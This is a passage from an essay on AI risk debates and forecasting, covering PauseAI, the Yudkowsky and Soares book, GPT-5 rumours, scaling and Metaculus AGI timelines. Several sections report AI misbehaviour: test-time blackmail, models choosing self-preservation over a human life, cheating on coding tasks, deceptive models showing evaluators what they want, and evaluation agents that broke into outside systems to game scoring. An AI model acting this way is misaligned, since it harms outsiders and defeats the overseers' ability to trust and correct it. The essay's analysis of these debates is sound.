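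The activist group PauseAI began in Utrecht in the same month. Its founder, Joep Meindertsma, put his job as head of a software firm on hold to organise protests, starting with one outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants to pause training of the most powerful general systems, create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and allow training only where developers can guarantee safety. The group describes the pause as temporary, but a condition that strict could keep it in force for decades. Meindertsma saw "a chance that we are facing extinction in a short frame of time". He named no year, and his wording is too vague to score as a prediction.

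### The 2025 book and the complaint about evidence

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title repeats the earlier claim. Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that survival was unattainable, and GPT-4 gave him a larger audience for that view. Lawfare noted in a review that his pessimism had remained stable while AI changed a great deal.

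The two men refuse to say when superhuman AI will come. "What is this obsession with timelines?" Yudkowsky asked the New York Times, as quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they write that it can be easy to predict what a technology will do but hard to predict when it will arrive. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons when he warned the United States in 1939, but he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years.

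Their other examples are all of progress that came sooner than expected. One is a New York Times article that put powered flight at least a million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. The opposite error is also common. In 1950, Alan Turing expected a machine to pass his test by 2000, about 25 years too early. Both kinds of error support their refusal to give a date, but only the first makes the matter seem urgent. Soares also sounded urgent when he told the reporter for KPBS's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) that time was running out.

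By then Yudkowsky and Soares could cite behaviour that nobody had seen in March 2023. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) lists six examples from the book's online appendix. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, and in an invented scenario several models chose to let a human die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. The other three examples are antisemitic outbursts by Musk's chatbot Grok, a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users, and chatbots that drove people into delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs that AIs have strange drives that usually, but not always, coincide with being helpful.

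Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they object that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also have implications for existing, weaker models. They find the six examples rare and recognizably human, and point out that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill anyone. They think developers made language models more controllable by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, and can keep doing so because AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable.

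If blackmail in a test counts as evidence for the theory, good behaviour across millions of conversations must count at least slightly against it. This objection is more serious than the one about dates, and the coin and cliff analogies do not answer it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because companies train models to show it, which is a good reason to discount the evidence but not to ignore it. Yudkowsky also told the New York Times that asking whether recent developments had changed his mind was like asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison is weak because physicists have observed many falling rocks, while nobody has observed a superintelligence.

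Good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve. In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky describes a stage at which AIs know what their developers want to see and show them that. A safe model and a deceptive one would then behave the same, so the gradual correction that Barnett and colleagues rely on would require some way to inspect a model's internals.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

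On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. This demand was much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the institute's own 2023 letter. One signatory said in Asia Times that it was not another temporary pause. Akhil later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

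Unlike the pause letter, the statement would in principle let developers keep training more capable models until they reached superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Developers would have no obvious way of knowing which training run would cross that threshold, the problem a compute limit was meant to solve. Supporters also disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

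Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, wrote that leading experts believed superintelligence was less than ten years away, which would mean before late 2035. According to the preamble of the campaign's statement, quoted in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the companies aim to build it in "the coming decade". It is too early to judge either claim.

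A national poll for the institute provided new evidence about public opinion. In it, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95 percent did not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because some of that 95 percent may have wanted only more regulation, and others may have had no opinion. The first figure shows that a ban was no longer a fringe position, but it is not evidence of how close superintelligence was.

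### The developers' own pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training because of what their models had done. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

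In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and running its most capable models with tools, according to the Associated Press.

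These steps fell short of the halt that Yudkowsky had demanded, because each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and Amodei wanted to control the speed of development rather than end it. But the companies were responding to failures of control that had already harmed outsiders, whereas in March 2023 the best-known example of a misbehaving model was a Bing chatbot that made threats.

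The break-in at Hugging Face also bears on the dispute over the book. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Barnett and colleagues had listed this kind of score-gaming among the most plausible risks, and they expected developers to correct it through repeated fixes. Yudkowsky had warned that developers would not get the goals they trained for. The incident fits both views, but OpenAI's second pause came less than six weeks after it announced the first, so at least its early fixes were not enough.

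## The rumour that GPT-5 would arrive in 2023 as AGI

On 27 March 2023, in the week between the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article, the software entrepreneur Siqi Chen, who posts on Twitter as blader (2023), wrote that he had been told that OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 that December and that the company expected it to achieve AGI. His post came much closer to dating AGI than the letter or the article, neither of which gave a year. The rumour was badly wrong about the date. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and Hendrycks and colleagues later scored it at 57 out of the 100 points that would make an AGI. The long wait for GPT-5 led other people to the opposite mistake of believing that AI had stopped improving.

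### What Chen wrote and what the press made of it

Chen did not name his source or define AGI. He predicted that everyone would "hotly debate" whether GPT-5 had achieved it, and took such a debate as a sign that it had. In further posts he explained how a program that only answers prompts could achieve AGI. Someone would give GPT-5 a goal and run it in a loop with ChatGPT's plugins, the add-ons that let the chatbot use outside tools. Three days later, Richards uploaded AutoGPT, which did much the same with GPT-4.

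In the same thread, Chen added that this was not "a consensus belief within openai", but that "non zero people there" held it. That is a much weaker claim, because at a company that exists to build AGI, somebody will usually think the next model might be AGI.

Some press coverage presented a second-hand remark as product news. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* called Chen a "tech insider and expert", although his company made financial software. The article included his correction and noted that OpenAI had not immediately replied to a request for comment. But it also told readers to expect GPT-5 later that year, while Chen had written only about the end of training. Inquirer's *GPT-5 Might Think Like A Human And Launch This Year* (2023) called his post a bombshell and gave December as the launch date. International Business Times' *GPT-5 Could Release By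 End Of The Year* later said Chen had predicted AGI by December, while MSPoweruser called the claim a rumour.

OpenAI released GPT-4 about half a year after finishing its training. On that schedule, a GPT-5 that finished training in December 2023 would have reached the public in the middle of 2024. So even if everything Chen had heard was true, the 2023 release date in the headlines was too early.

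Others besides Chen raised such expectations. In February, before GPT-4 was out, the bank Morgan Stanley claimed, based on Nvidia's sales of graphics chips, that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Digital Trends' *GPT-5 could soon change the world in one incredible way* reported that OpenAI had officially predicted a GPT-4.5 for September or October 2023. That model came out in February 2025.

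### Altman's denials

Sam Altman contradicted the rumour within three weeks. Speaking by video to an event at MIT on 13 April, he complained about the claim in an early draft of the pause letter that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo. AIwire (2023) reported that he said the company was still doing other things on top of GPT-4, with safety issues that the letter had left out. That same month, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) described his view that the era of ever-larger models was ending.

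He was more specific on 16 May, when he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Asked whether he would support a six-month pause, he said that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. That period ended in mid-November, and a large training run takes months, so a run that began afterwards could not have finished by the end of 2023. On 8 June, at an event in India, he said that OpenAI was still looking for the new ideas GPT-5 would need and was "nowhere close to it".

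Later reporting supports Altman's statement that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 "for some time", although he had an interest in calming people down in spring 2023, when a pause letter was circulating and senators were discussing licences for AI. Apart from the rumours of early 2023, the first press reports of GPT-5 in training seem to date from March 2024. TechSpot recalled them that December because the model had still not appeared.

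The parts of Chen's claim need separate verdicts. The training schedule was *too fast*. Someone at OpenAI may have had such a schedule in March, and the company may have dropped it by May, but Chen passed it on as a date. The prediction that GPT-5 would achieve AGI was also *too fast*, even by his own very loose test. When GPT-5 came out, people were debating whether AI had stalled, and few were hotly debating whether the model was AGI. The claim about what OpenAI's staff expected in March 2023 is *not scorable*, because nobody outside the company can check it.

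### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released a new model every few months and kept the name GPT-5 for later. The table lists the main releases, with compute figures based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Release | Months after GPT-4 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8 | About the same training compute as GPT-4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 | Nearly twice GPT-4's training compute |
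| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 23 | About three times GPT-4's training compute |
| o3 | April 2025 | 25 | Second generation of reasoning model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | A fast model and a reasoning model in one system |

On the day GPT-5 came out, *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) recalled that many had expected it in 2024, about a year after GPT-4, and described the models in between as incremental. Although GPT-5 was later than they expected, it came 29 months after GPT-4, a shorter gap than the 34 months between GPT-3 (May 2020) and GPT-4. Someone who assumed in March 2023 that the next gap would be as long as the last would have predicted GPT-5 for January 2026.

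That forecast required no inside information and would have been off by five months. People who expected GPT-5 within a year were probably counting from ChatGPT's release.

### Orion

OpenAI spent much of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a very large model code-named Orion, which its staff at first regarded as GPT-5. According to OODA Loop's summary of the Wall Street Journal article *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), the project had been under way for more than eighteen months by December 2024, so it began by about June 2023 at the latest. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and had run into new problems each time. Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024.

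Microsoft's expectation is close to what Chen's rumour implied, allowing for the usual delay before release. This suggests that it was reasonable to expect a GPT-5 in 2024 and that people who knew OpenAI well expected it too, though it doesn't show that Chen's source was good.

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* (November 2024) quoted a report in The Information that staff who had used Orion found it better than earlier models, but by a much smaller margin than GPT-4 over GPT-3. It handled language better but perhaps not programming. Bloomberg, as quoted by Econlib, reported that Orion struggled with coding questions it had not been trained on. In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. When it launched on 27 February, Fortune (2025) wrote that it would be the last model built by the old method of training ever-bigger models on ever more data.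 According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Gary Marcus took Orion's new name as an admission of failure. He thought OpenAI could get no further with Orion and did not dare call it GPT-5, because nobody would have taken it seriously as AGI.

There is a duller explanation for part of the disappointment. Epoch reckons that OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. On the curve OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss, every tenfold increase cuts the removable error by the same proportion, so progress depends on the logarithm of the compute:

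share of a generation = log(increase in compute) / log(100)

A tenfold increase in training compute is half a generation. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 used about three times as much as GPT-4, which is about a quarter of a generation. On either figure, "4.5" was a fair name, and the scaling curve implied a smaller improvement than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tested this on Meta's Llama 3, a family of models of very different sizes that came out within eight months, so the differences between them come mostly from compute rather than better methods. Extending their trend to GPT-4.5 gave benchmark scores roughly equal to its actual scores, or slightly lower. This assumes that OpenAI used ten times GPT-4's compute. If the true figure was closer to three times, GPT-4.5 did better than the trend.

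Even so, Orion was not a good product. OpenAI launched it only to customers paying $200 a month because the company lacked the computing capacity to offer it more widely at once. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found Orion worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. The curve seems to have held, but OpenAI still had good reason to stop following it.

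### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Every earlier GPT had probably needed more training compute than the model before it. Epoch thinks GPT-5 was an exception because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training, the long stage of next-word prediction, as for everything afterwards. The methods behind reasoning models changed that balance and, by Epoch's rough estimate, let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

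Epoch gives an example with round numbers, in which a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. With the new methods, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train would perform as well after the same $2 million of refinement, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself to get a better model than either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. According to Epoch, it didn't because it was short of time. The methods need many experiments, which run slowly on a large model, and many suitable problems to train on. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and many people had been expecting a GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

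This is an informed outside estimate, since OpenAI publishes none of the figures, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, including experiments, in 2024, and projected about $9 billion for 2025. GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, therefore, even though its final run was smaller.

Epoch did not expect the saving to last. It cites an estimate that compute for this later stage grows tenfold every four months. If that compute started at a hundredth of the pre-training budget, it would equal the whole budget after eight months, and further progress would then require heavy spending again. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

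### How big the two steps were

If compute had been the measure, GPT-5 would hardly have deserved a new number. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared what the models could do. Few tests can show both steps, because nearly all of those on which GPT-3 scored anything were too easy by the time of GPT-5. METR's time horizon is an exception, and on METR's original set of tasks the two steps look like this (the last two columns are arithmetic):

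| Step | Months | 50% horizon | Growth | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 36-fold | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 5.4 minutes to 2 h 17 min | 25-fold | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a little smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it took less time, so the pace was about the same. METR's newer tasks give 61-fold growth for the second step, but that figure can't go in this table because the GPT-3 figure comes from the older tasks. The GPT-3 numbers are also less reliable than the rest, because a nine-second task barely counts as work. Still, by this measure, GPT-5 came close to meeting Yudkowsky's condition that it be as big a step as GPT-4.

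Epoch also compared gains on other benchmarks and found dramatic improvements in both periods. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because Epoch deliberately picked tests that were well known at the time and hard for the older model, which more or less guarantees a large gain for the newer one. Epoch acknowledged that the choice was subjective and that percentage points are a crude measure of progress. However, for some tests it could find scores only for later, better versions of GPT-4, so it probably understated the gain in the second period.

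Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that, on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that he named MMLU and HumanEval when its journalist asked which benchmarks he meant. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86 and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. On HumanEval, the scores were 0, 67 and 93.4.

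Both comparisons are limited by the tests' maximum scores. GPT-4 left only 14 points to gain on MMLU, so no later model could repeat its 42-point jump. On HumanEval, GPT-4 failed 33 percent of the problems and GPT-5 failed 6.6 percent, a fivefold reduction in failures but a gain of only 26 points. The difference was plain on tests with more room for improvement, such as SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65 percent. Obsolete also reports that a million tokens cost $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5.

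He concedes one difference between the steps. GPT-3 could barely follow instructions, but its successors could, which made the technology usable by everybody. A later model that does the same things far more reliably may improve just as much on METR's tasks without widening the technology's use to a comparable degree.

### Why the step felt smaller

Hardly anyone went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If a total improvement R arrives in n equal steps, each step is

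R^(1/n)

The earlier table has five models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the horizon grew 25-fold in six steps, which would have been about 1.7-fold each if they were equal. The actual steps were uneven, but the last was close to that size. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 times that of o3, released four months earlier.

The users who were amazed in March 2023 had been using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. METR estimated GPT-3.5's time horizon at 36 seconds, so these users saw a ninefold improvement within four months, largely because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on an old model. After GPT-4, competition pushed companies to release models almost as soon as they had trained them.

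Competitors also took away much of GPT-5's novelty. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on Epoch's index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, Epoch AI recorded a score of 35 percent for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87 percent in July 2025. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored in about the same range as Grok and Google's Gemini, according to Wildeford's *GPT-5*. He found it no better than Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and ahead in advanced mathematics, though in line with the existing trend. In his subtitle, he called it a small step for intelligence and a giant leap for normal people, presumably because most people had never used the strongest earlier models.

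OpenAI made GPT-5's reception worse. It withdrew the older models without warning, the launch had technical faults, and users could not tell which of the models inside GPT-5 was answering them. Altman brought the old model back and told reporters at a dinner that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025). He had also raised expectations by comparing GPT-5 to an adviser with a doctorate in any subject and saying that it scared him. In 2023 he had joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally.

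The headlines were gloomy. The New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete links this mood to the government's decision soon afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The timing fits, but the decision could have had other causes.

### The claims that AI had hit a wall

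By then, people had been announcing a plateau for well over a year. In March 2022, Marcus argued that deep learning, the method behind all these models, was "hitting a wall". The phrase looked foolish when GPT-4 came out a year later, but his claim was narrower than his title. He thought more data and compute alone would not stop models from inventing facts or teach them to reason abstractly. Altman responded by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" (Fortune, 2025).

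Marcus returned to the subject in April 2024 with *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, which began with a popular claim by the writer Ethan Mollick that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus had looked up the study behind the claim and found that it measured how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling. He was right that this is not a measure of capability, since halving the compute needed for the same work makes a model cheaper without making it twice as capable. His case for diminishing returns was also fair on the evidence at the time, because the top score on Epoch's index had barely risen in a year.

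His timing was unlucky, since Epoch AI later dated the acceleration in its index to about that same month.

The second wave came in November 2024 with the reports on Orion. Google's next Gemini was also disappointing its makers, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic had postponed Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start his own laboratory, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training had plateaued. His view carried more weight than Marcus's because he had been among the main believers in scale. One explanation was that the companies were running out of good text to train on. In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus took the reports as vindication.

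"There is no wall," Altman wrote in reply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that scaling would probably continue, but admitted that he had only past experience to go on. Both men were raising or spending billions on that assumption, so their confidence is poor evidence. Noam Brown, who had worked on o1 at OpenAI, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds over a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker has exact rules, so the same method might not have worked for language, but o1-preview, released two months earlier, suggested that it did.

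The strength of the sceptics' case depends on what "scaling" means. If it means only more pre-training, they had a good case. OpenAI's biggest attempt ended as GPT-4.5, and Epoch found that most of the leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. If it means using more computation in any way that works, scaling continued, because reasoning models use enormous amounts of it. In "CONFIRMED", Marcus had defined scaling as adding data and compute without fundamental changes to the architecture. Reasoning models are hard to classify under that definition because they are the same kind of network as before, but trained differently.

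Marcus was largely right, at least about OpenAI, that pre-training alone would stop producing the gains it had before, though the Llama comparison suggests that returns shrank along the expected curve rather than collapsing. He also never said that AI would stop improving. In April 2024 he raised a plateau in language models only as a possibility, and when Altman renamed Orion, he wrote that the death of pure scaling "is not the death of AI".

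Many readers drew the stronger conclusion from these reports that AI itself was levelling off. That conclusion underestimated the pace of progress. The record on Epoch's index rose by 18.8 points between the release of o1-preview in September 2024 and December 2025.

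## Crowd forecasts of AGI before and after GPT-4

Expectations about AI rose and fell several times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the forecasting website Metaculus recorded them over time. Anyone can submit predictions to Metaculus, which combines them into a running community forecast and scores them once the outcome is known. Since 2020 it has asked when general AI will arrive, in an easier and a harder version. Over about a year ending in spring 2023, the median date moved almost 17 years earlier for the easier version and almost 26 years earlier for the harder one. Most of this movement came before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it was not mainly a reaction to the release.

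### The two questions

The easier version, the "weaker question" below, now asks about the first "weakly general AI". An early text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, called the same thing simply AGI. A single system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for programs that pass as human in conversation;
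- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or to report its progress in the game, so four specialised programs joined together would not count. A demonstration settles the question, and so does a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could meet all the requirements. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote.

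The "stronger question" is about the first general AI system. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions to expose the machine. With suitable robot hardware, it must assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from written instructions. It must also average at least 90 percent on MMLU, where GPT-4 had scored 86.4, and solve interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

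A system could meet either list of criteria without matching humans across most intellectual tasks. In an April 2022 comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), Ryan Carey warned that the weaker question's four tasks were "already almost solved" and that solving them would not be enough to automate all human work. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the stronger question's robotics requirement is too strict, because a system could do most remote jobs without meeting it. It also argues that the list is too lax, because it includes no long projects or original science.

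### How much of the fall came before GPT-4

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the medians that became well known in spring 2023. In about a year, the median for the weaker question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026, and the median for the stronger one from mid-2057 to October 2031. The table lists these figures with others from bloggers, researchers and archived copies of the Metaculus website.

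| Date of reading | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | – |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | January 2032 |
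| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

On the weaker question, the median had already made 15 years of the 16¾-year shift by 9 December 2022, three months before GPT-4. *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded that reading and concluded that ChatGPT, then nine days old, hadn't made much difference.

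The drop in the forecast for the stronger question came later. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the forecast stood at 2040 at the end of October 2022, so about two thirds of the drop came before ChatGPT. The remaining nine years or so came between then and spring 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that period, and the readings are too far apart to separate their effects.

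The largest single drop on the weaker question came in April 2022. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that the median had drifted around the 2040s for a year and then fallen to 2033 within a week. Three advances had appeared at about that time: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper, which suggested that developers had been using their training compute inefficiently. The blogger doubted that these were bigger news than GPT-3 had been, and found it odd that they should halve the predicted time until AGI.

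He also suggested that the forecasters may have been reacting to one another's alarm as well as to the new models. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had just announced in very emotional terms that he expected humanity to lose. Nobody can tell from the median how much the alarm and the models each contributed.

The choice of starting point also makes the fall look larger. The crowd's forecast on the weaker question was 2032 in August 2020, then rose to 2047 over the next fourteen months. One commenter wondered whether it rose because OpenAI had not announced a GPT-4. By spring 2023, the forecast was only about six years earlier than it had been in August 2020.

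### The extrapolation to Halloween 2023

Ten days after GPT-4's release, Chris_Leong (2023) reported the new medians on LessWrong in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* and called them concerning. A reader, Gabe M, plotted the history of the stronger question, drew a straight line through it, and asked when the forecast date would meet the actual date.

Suppose the median lies G years ahead and falls by r years every year. After t years, the forecast has moved rt years closer and the calendar has moved t years forward, so the remaining gap is G − (1 + r)t. It closes when

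t = G / (1 + r)

In Gabe M's straight-line fit, the forecast date for AGI moved 5.5 years earlier each year and would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. Another reader, gwern, pointed out that a single straight line fit poorly because the forecasts had drifted later throughout 2021 and then moved sharply earlier. Gabe M refitted the line using only the data from 2022 onwards. The rate rose to 16 years per year, which put AGI at 31 October 2023. With G at 10 years, the formula gives a t of 10/17 of a year, or about seven months, which is nearly the same answer.

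At the slower rate, the same G gives 10/6.5, or about a year and a half, which leads to October 2024. Gabe M's date is a year later because his line ran well above the recent forecasts. For his line to reach the current date in October 2025 at that rate, it must have been about 16½ years ahead in March 2023, when the real median was about ten years ahead. The method therefore gives three dates spanning two years, depending on which data go into the line and where it starts.

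A third commenter, dsj, read the same chart as one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat, noisy stretch. That reading turned out better, because the median forecast on the stronger question was almost the same in December 2024 as in spring 2023.

The method has a deeper fault than the choice of line. A forecaster who expects to believe something next month should believe it already. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* sets out the proof for any fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2030. If p is the forecaster's probability for that event, then

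p today = the average of p tomorrow, over everything that might happen in between

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance at 40 percent and is waiting for a new model. If the model impresses, the estimate will rise to 60 percent, and if it disappoints, the estimate will fall to 20. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 40. If the forecaster expected to end up at 60 either way, the right estimate today would be 60. Past revisions reflect past news, and they are no reason to expect the next news to point the same way.

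Coherent forecasts can still rise more often than they fall. A forecast of 80 percent can rise to 85 four times in five and fall to 60 the fifth, and the average is still 80. The rule also applies only to the probability of a fixed event, while a median date can drift for other reasons. Real crowds may update too slowly, in which case a trend carries some information. The right response then is to move somewhat further than the crowd has, not to extrapolate the trend until it implies that AGI already exists.

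Applying the same method eighteen months earlier shows how unreliable it is. In the 14 months between August 2020 and October 2021, the weaker question's median moved about 15 years later, so r was roughly −13. The forecast date was receding much faster than the calendar advanced, so the two lines would never have met. AGI did not arrive on 31 October 2023 or 9 October 2025, so both extrapolations were too early, though Gabe M presented them more as a curiosity than as his own forecast.

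### The medians after spring 2023

January 2026 passed without a system that settled the weaker question. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028, more than two and a half years later than the crowd had predicted a little over three years before. The median for the stronger question first moved earlier. A stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) from February 2025 shows a median of April 2030, well before the date forecast in spring 2023. A year later the median was April 2033.

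The forecasts then quickly shortened again. On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027 for the weaker question and 8 November 2030 for the stronger one. Both dates were earlier than July's by almost a year or more. The weaker question's median was still 20 months later than in spring 2023, while the stronger question's was 11 months earlier.

Individual forecasters changed their predictions in a similar way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* found that people moved their forecasts earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Everyone in its sample who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

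### What the later dates reflect

Part of the slippage comes simply from time passing. When a month goes by without AGI, forecasters have to spread the probability they had put on that month over the remaining ones, which moves the median later. If the median date passes without AGI, the half of the probability that came before it is ruled out, and the new median is the old upper quartile (the date before which the crowd had put 75 percent of its probability).

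In late December 2024, the weaker question had a median of 14 October 2026 and an upper quartile of 8 May 2029, according to a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). If forecasters had learned nothing by 14 October 2026 except that no such system had arrived, their median should have moved to the old upper quartile, in May 2029. Twelve days after that October date, the crowd's actual median was September 2027, twenty months earlier than May 2029. The news over those 22 months had therefore made forecasters expect weakly general AI sooner than they otherwise would have, although their median was later than before.

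In October 2026, the crowd put about a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Without that quarter, the median would be roughly autumn 2028, which is closer to May 2029 but still earlier.

The passage of time without AGI is a poorer explanation for the change in the stronger question, whose median moved three years later between February 2025 and February 2026. At the start of that period, the crowd gave only a 25 percent chance of AGI arriving before October 2026, so it must have given a considerably lower chance of AGI arriving by February 2026. Forecasters seem to have become more pessimistic about AGI coming soon. Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast, says that forecasts shortened sharply after OpenAI's o1 and o3, then lengthened as the limitations of reasoning models became apparent.

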